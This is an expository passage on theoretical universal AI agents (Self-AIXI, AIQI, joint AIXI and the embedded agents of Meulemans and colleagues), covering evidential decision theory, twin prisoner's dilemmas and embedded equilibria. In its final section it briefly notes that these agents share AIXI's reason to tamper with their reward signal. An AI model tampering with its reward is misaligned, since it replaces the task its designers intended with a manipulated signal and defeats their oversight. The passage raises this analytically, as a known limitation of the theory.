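Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. It has two separate sets of beliefs. One is a mixture $\xi$ of possible environments, as in AIXI. The other is a mixture $\zeta$ of policies that the agent might itself be running. After a history $h$, it takes the action

$$\arg\max_a Q_{\xi,\zeta}(h,a),$$

where $Q_{\xi,\zeta}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

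Self-AIXI therefore plans only one step ahead. A chess player could do the same, judging each possible move by how well she expects to play afterwards. At first she expects to blunder. She then learns from her record that she always picks the move that looks best one step ahead, and comes to expect this of herself. Her judgement of a position now includes one step of planning, so choosing a move on that basis amounts to planning two steps. Once she expects that of herself too, her choices amount to planning three steps, and so on.

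Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions. One is that $\zeta$ gives positive weight to the policy the agent runs. This is another grain of truth problem, which Wyeth and colleagues solved with a reflective oracle. Another assumption limits how much worse the agent's expected later play may be after an arbitrary action than after the actions it expects to take. According to Meulemans and colleagues, Solomonoff-type mixtures violate this assumption.

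Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, report a proof that Self-AIXI becomes nearly optimal without the troublesome condition. They also describe AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action, given its own behavior, and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it acts at random with a small fixed probability. If the agent adds up rewards over ten steps, for example, it has to wait ten steps to learn each total, so AIQI runs several predictors in parallel, each using totals recorded at least ten steps apart.

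If AIQI's predictors contain a grain of truth, its designers can choose settings that eventually keep its shortfall from the best achievable value within any given margin. AIQI's random actions matter because Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this in general for margins below a quarter of the full range of values. As with Thompson sampling, an agent that has entered a trap can still meet this standard.

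Self-AIXI predicts its own actions, but it does not treat itself as part of its environment. It gives each pair of a policy and an environment a prior weight equal to the product of their separate weights, so its actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and its percepts change only its beliefs about its environment. If the environment contains a copy of Self-AIXI, the agent learns nothing about the copy from discovering its own tendency to cooperate.

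### One prior over the whole history

Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way to drop this independence. Their agent, joint AIXI, has a single Solomonoff-type prior over complete histories, in which actions and percepts alternate. Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ predicts both. When the agent considers action $a$ after history $h$, its probability for the next percept $e$ is

$$\sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e \mid ha), \qquad w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}.$$

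The weight $w_i(ha)$ depends on the probability that hypothesis $i$ assigned to the history $h$ together with the action $a$ under consideration. Hypotheses that assigned the action a higher probability gain weight, so the action counts as evidence about the world.

At the lamp machine, where left pays 10 dollars on type A only and right always pays 6, an ordinary agent that hasn't seen the lamp presses right. Joint AIXI can choose differently if it has two equally weighted hypotheses: either the machine is type A and the agent presses left with probability 0.9, or the machine is type B and the agent presses left with probability 0.1. Conditional on the agent pressing left, the probability of type A is 0.9 and left is worth 9 dollars, so joint AIXI presses left. This is evidential decision theory (EDT) applied one action at a time. Wyeth and Hutter call the rule somewhat short-sighted, because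 the agent does not condition on the later actions it intends to take.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. AIXI's own mixture learns this rule, and the probability it assigns to the sequence of correct rewards never falls below a fixed positive number. Wyeth and Hutter use a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that the joint prior never settles on the rule for some infinite sequences of actions. Its probability for the correct next reward keeps dropping clearly below 1, and its probability for the whole sequence of correct rewards tends to zero.

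Normalisation removes this failure by dividing the prior's probabilities for the next symbol, which may add up to less than 1, by their sum. If the agent gives the correct reward a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, the normalised probability of the correct reward is about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with normalisation the agent's probability for the correct percept tends to 1 in every computable deterministic environment, whatever the actions. It follows that in the copying environment the lost probability goes to the possibility that the history ends, not to the wrong reward. Martin and colleagues interpret the end of the history as the agent's death.

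The failure also depends on who chooses the actions. AIXI-type agents choose by a procedure that none of their hypotheses can represent, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses. The harmful action sequences are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. The theorem therefore shows only that the usual guarantee is missing in the copying environment, not that joint AIXI behaves badly there. Wyeth and Hutter also leave open whether normalisation helps when the environment is random, though they think it unlikely, and whether the agent learns as fast as AIXI.

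They mention a compromise that may deserve more attention, which is to first turn each joint hypothesis into an environment and then weight it only by how well it predicted the percepts. Up to a constant factor, the resulting mixture matches or beats both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's. It keeps hypotheses in which actions provide evidence, but they gain no weight merely for predicting the agent's actions.

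### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues also study an agent that predicts actions and percepts together, but its hypotheses include the truth about itself. They call a joint description of an agent and its environment a "universe". The agent weights each universe and updates the weights after every action and percept. Its forecasts of its own actions form a self-model, and its forecasts of percepts given actions form an environment model. An "embedded best response" is a policy that maximises expected reward under the environment model.

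The agent must give every action a positive probability in every situation, because otherwise its forecast of what follows an action could be 0/0. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a grain of uncertainty. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy it.

If all the universes in the agent's prior are deterministic, taking an action rules out every universe in which the agent does something else at that point. The agent then acts as if it were choosing which universe to live in, although the choice was settled from the start. If its prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true universe nonzero probability, its predictions become accurate for both percepts and its own actions. But the true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on its prior, so changing the prior also changes the universe it must include.

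An agent of this kind can use what it knows about itself to predict others. Meulemans and colleagues define the functional similarity in a universe made up of policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$ as

$$S = \log \frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)},$$

where $w(\pi,\nu)$ is the prior weight of the pair, and $w(\pi)$ and $w(\nu)$ are the total weights of the policy and of the environment. The average of $S$ over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, which measures how much knowing one tells the agent about the other.

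Suppose there are two policies, cooperate and defect, and the agent assigns a probability of one half to the other player being a copy. Otherwise, an independent fair coin toss decides the other player's policy. The universe in which both cooperate has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, while the separate weights of the two players' policies, 0.5 each, multiply to 0.25. The similarity of this universe is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, about 0.58 bits. A universe in which the agent cooperates and the other player defects has a similarity of −1 bit, and the weighted average over all four universes is about 0.19 bits. If every universe had a similarity of zero, the agent would behave exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

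The measure $S$ partly answers MacAskill's complaint that there is often no fact about whether two processes compute the same function, because it makes similarity a matter of degree. In the algorithmic version, similarity depends on how well two programs compress together. MacAskill's two calculators, one of which shows its answers with the sign reversed, compress together almost as well as two identical ones. But Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that $S$ measures any dependence in the prior, whatever its source. A prior that paired agents with unlike opponents could give an equally high $S$.

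### Twins who do not know that they are twins

Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about its payoff in the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents are copies of each other, but neither knows this. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy and probability $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic policies.

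Let $m$ be the prior probability that a policy drawn at random would have made all the moves seen so far. Under the copying hypothesis, one draw has to account for both players' moves. If the players are independent, two draws have to, so that hypothesis pays the factor $m$ twice. The agent's probability that it faces a copy is therefore

$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m}.$$

When the agent supposes that it cooperates or defects, $p$ stays the same, but what it expects a copy to do changes. Against a copy, cooperating yields 1 more than defecting. Against an independent player, it yields 1 less, whatever that player does. The agent therefore cooperates exactly when $p$ is above one half.

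Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $m$ halves with each of the first few rounds of mutual defection.

| Round | $m$ | Probability of facing a copy | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | defect |
| 2 | 0.5 | 18% | defect |
| 3 | 0.25 | 31% | defect |
| 4 | 0.125 | 47% | defect |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 64% | cooperate |

They cooperate forever from round 5, because every match makes independence less likely. A player who was not a copy could exploit such an agent in this way only once, since a single mismatch would refute the copying hypothesis. The outcome also depends on the prior. If a fifth of the prior weight belongs to policies that always defect against a defector, $m$ never falls below 0.2, so the agents defect forever unless $\alpha$ is above one sixth.

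Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor supports a large $\alpha$, because the description of a universe with two identical agents is only about half as long as that of one with two different agents. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the prior in the example multiplies the weights of two different agents and so already penalises the pair for the length of both programs. Simplicity therefore favours a copy over any particular different opponent, but it does not determine $\alpha$, the total weight of all the copying universes. The value of $\alpha$ depends on details such as how briefly the chosen programming language can express "run the same program twice".

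### Equilibria for agents that resemble each other

Nash equilibrium is defined by assuming that if one player changed strategy, the others would not, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues replace this assumption with the players' own beliefs about how their choices are connected.

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player's policy is an embedded best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict the course of play. In the approximate version, the predictions only have to be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. If the players' priors contain a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, then for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, play in a repeated game eventually reaches an approximate equilibrium.

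Suppose twins play a single round, and each gives probability $1-\varepsilon$ to both cooperating and $\varepsilon$ to both defecting. Conditional on its own action, each player is certain that the other does the same, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and both cooperate. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the belief comes to match what happens, and mutual cooperation is an exact subjective embedded equilibrium.

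An *embedded equilibrium* adds a rule, shared by all players, for working out what an untaken action would have implied. The rule is a probability distribution over the universes that nature or a designer allows. It might reflect genetic kinship or the fact that a program is training against itself. If the rule for the twins allows only universes in which both make the same choice, mutual cooperation is also an embedded equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium under the rule that the other players' policies stay fixed. If all players start from the same prior over universes, play in a repeated game approaches an approximate embedded equilibrium.

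The limit used for the twins affects whether they cooperate, as well as avoiding a division by zero. If the vanishing probability $\varepsilon$ were assigned instead to the case in which the agent defects and the other cooperates, the limiting belief about actual play would still be that both certainly cooperate. But defecting would now have an expected payoff of 3, and cooperation would break down. The value of the untaken action depends on how a ratio behaves as its numerator and denominator both approach zero. The same dependence led a logical inductor to undervalue the ten-dollar bill. In the embedded equilibrium, someone has to specify the ratio's limit as part of the rule.

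### A grain of truth for whole universes

The convergence results need a class of universes that includes agents reasoning about that same class. Meulemans and colleagues obtain one from reflective oracles, and also define a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor. It answers questions such as "Given this history, is the probability that the next bit is 1 above 0.7?" The probability comes from a weighted mixture of all machines that can consult this oracle, subject to a limit on their queries. Like a reflective oracle, it may randomise its answer when the probability equals the threshold, and a fixed-point argument shows that it exists.

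The new oracle stays closer to Solomonoff's original predictor because it leaves the missing probability of machines that never halt unassigned, instead of distributing it among their outputs. Reflective oracles allow agents to have different priors and plan over an infinite future, but all agents that use the new oracle must share one prior, and each machine must fix in advance how many times it will query the oracle before its next bit of output. That rules out planning over an infinite future, so these agents plan a limited number of steps ahead and use their self-model for the rest.

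### AI systems that predict actions and percepts

Meulemans and colleagues present their agents as an idealised model of AI systems built on large predictive models. Such a predictive model is trained on sequences of interleaved actions and observations and learns to predict both. Developers usually use it only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the past. Meulemans and colleagues think this works badly among other learners, whose behaviour keeps changing, and they want agents to use the predictive model to foresee those changes. They also point out that AI systems built from the same base model function similarly, so each could use its own likely choice to predict what the others will choose.

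They give two reasons for adopting EDT. It allows forms of cooperation that causal decision theory (CDT) rules out, and it fits predictive models, which estimate what usually accompanies an action and can't easily be used to work out what would happen if someone intervened. The second reason describes a limitation of the models, so it does little to show that the resulting decisions are good. Suppose a model learns from records of people who carried umbrellas, but not from the forecasts they had read. The model then treats carrying an umbrella as evidence of rain, so an EDT agent that wants sunshine leaves its umbrella at home.

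This is the smoking lesion problem again, and the definition of functional similarity does not rule it out. The joint AIXI agent at the lamp machine has the same problem if a factory supplies type A machines to agents that prefer the left button. Pressing left is then evidence that the agent has the better machine, but it does not improve the machine. A long history helps with actions the agent often takes, because an agent that has already observed its own preference learns little from one more press. The agent would still learn a great deal from an action it almost never takes, much of it about the strange universes in which it would take that action, as in the cosmic ray case.

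The agents also condition on everything they have seen, so in counterfactual mugging they refuse to pay Omega once the coin has landed tails. Functional decision theory recommends paying, but Meulemans and colleagues set it aside because they find it hard to formalise for agents that act repeatedly.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

False beliefs about actions that nobody takes can last even when agents predict actual play correctly, as with the players who expected any change of strategy to end all reward. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents do not know how the environment assigns rewards, any set of deterministic policies, even foolish ones, is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. The theorem that agents converge to such equilibria therefore rules out very little in that setting. By contrast, agents in a repeated game who know their own payoffs can be wrong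 only about how the other players would respond.

In the same general setting, much of the contrast with ordinary Bayesian agents disappears. An ordinary agent can believe that its environment copies its moves, and so cooperate because it thinks this causes the other player to do the same. Subjective embedded equilibria and their ordinary counterparts then coincide mathematically. Meulemans and colleagues reply with a claim about priors rather than behaviour, that a universe with two identical agents is a more natural hypothesis than an environment that copies moves.

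The usual way to correct false beliefs about untaken actions is to try those actions. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling to their agents, but exploration would leave the twins worse off. In the model, the players' moves within any one universe are independent given the history, and they are linked only by the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in. Suppose each twin defects at random once in a hundred rounds, independently of the other. By the convergence theorem, each must eventually learn that the other nearly always cooperates in those rounds. Each then expects almost 3 from defecting, and the twins stop cooperating. They keep cooperating only if they also share their random choices. AIQI, whose design requires random actions, would likewise learn to defect against a copy of itself if it cared only about the current round.

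What the twins learn may not be true. Their data show what happens when one of them defects at random, but they need to know what would happen if their common program chose to defect. The would-be security guard's experience of random theft was misleading in the same way.

### What unlimited computation leaves out

A universe can include damage to the agent, such as an anvil falling on its computer, after which its actions are all zeros. But an agent that computes its full best response ignores its self-model and plans as though it will choose its later actions freely. When it imagines acting normally after the anvil has fallen, it gives more weight to universes in which the anvil did no harm, so it can underestimate the danger even though its hypotheses include it. An agent that plans only one step ahead and uses its self-model to predict its later actions takes the zeros into account, so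 it models its own place in the world better in this case, despite planning less thoroughly.

Both kinds of agent still exchange actions and percepts in a fixed order and pursue a reward that arrives as part of a percept, so they have the same reason as AIXI to tamper with the reward. Their calculations also take place outside time. An agent inside the world would have to guess how closely another program resembles its own, because no program can compute in general how well two programs compress together. The embedded agents are uncertain only about which universe they inhabit, not about what a universe they have already described will do next.
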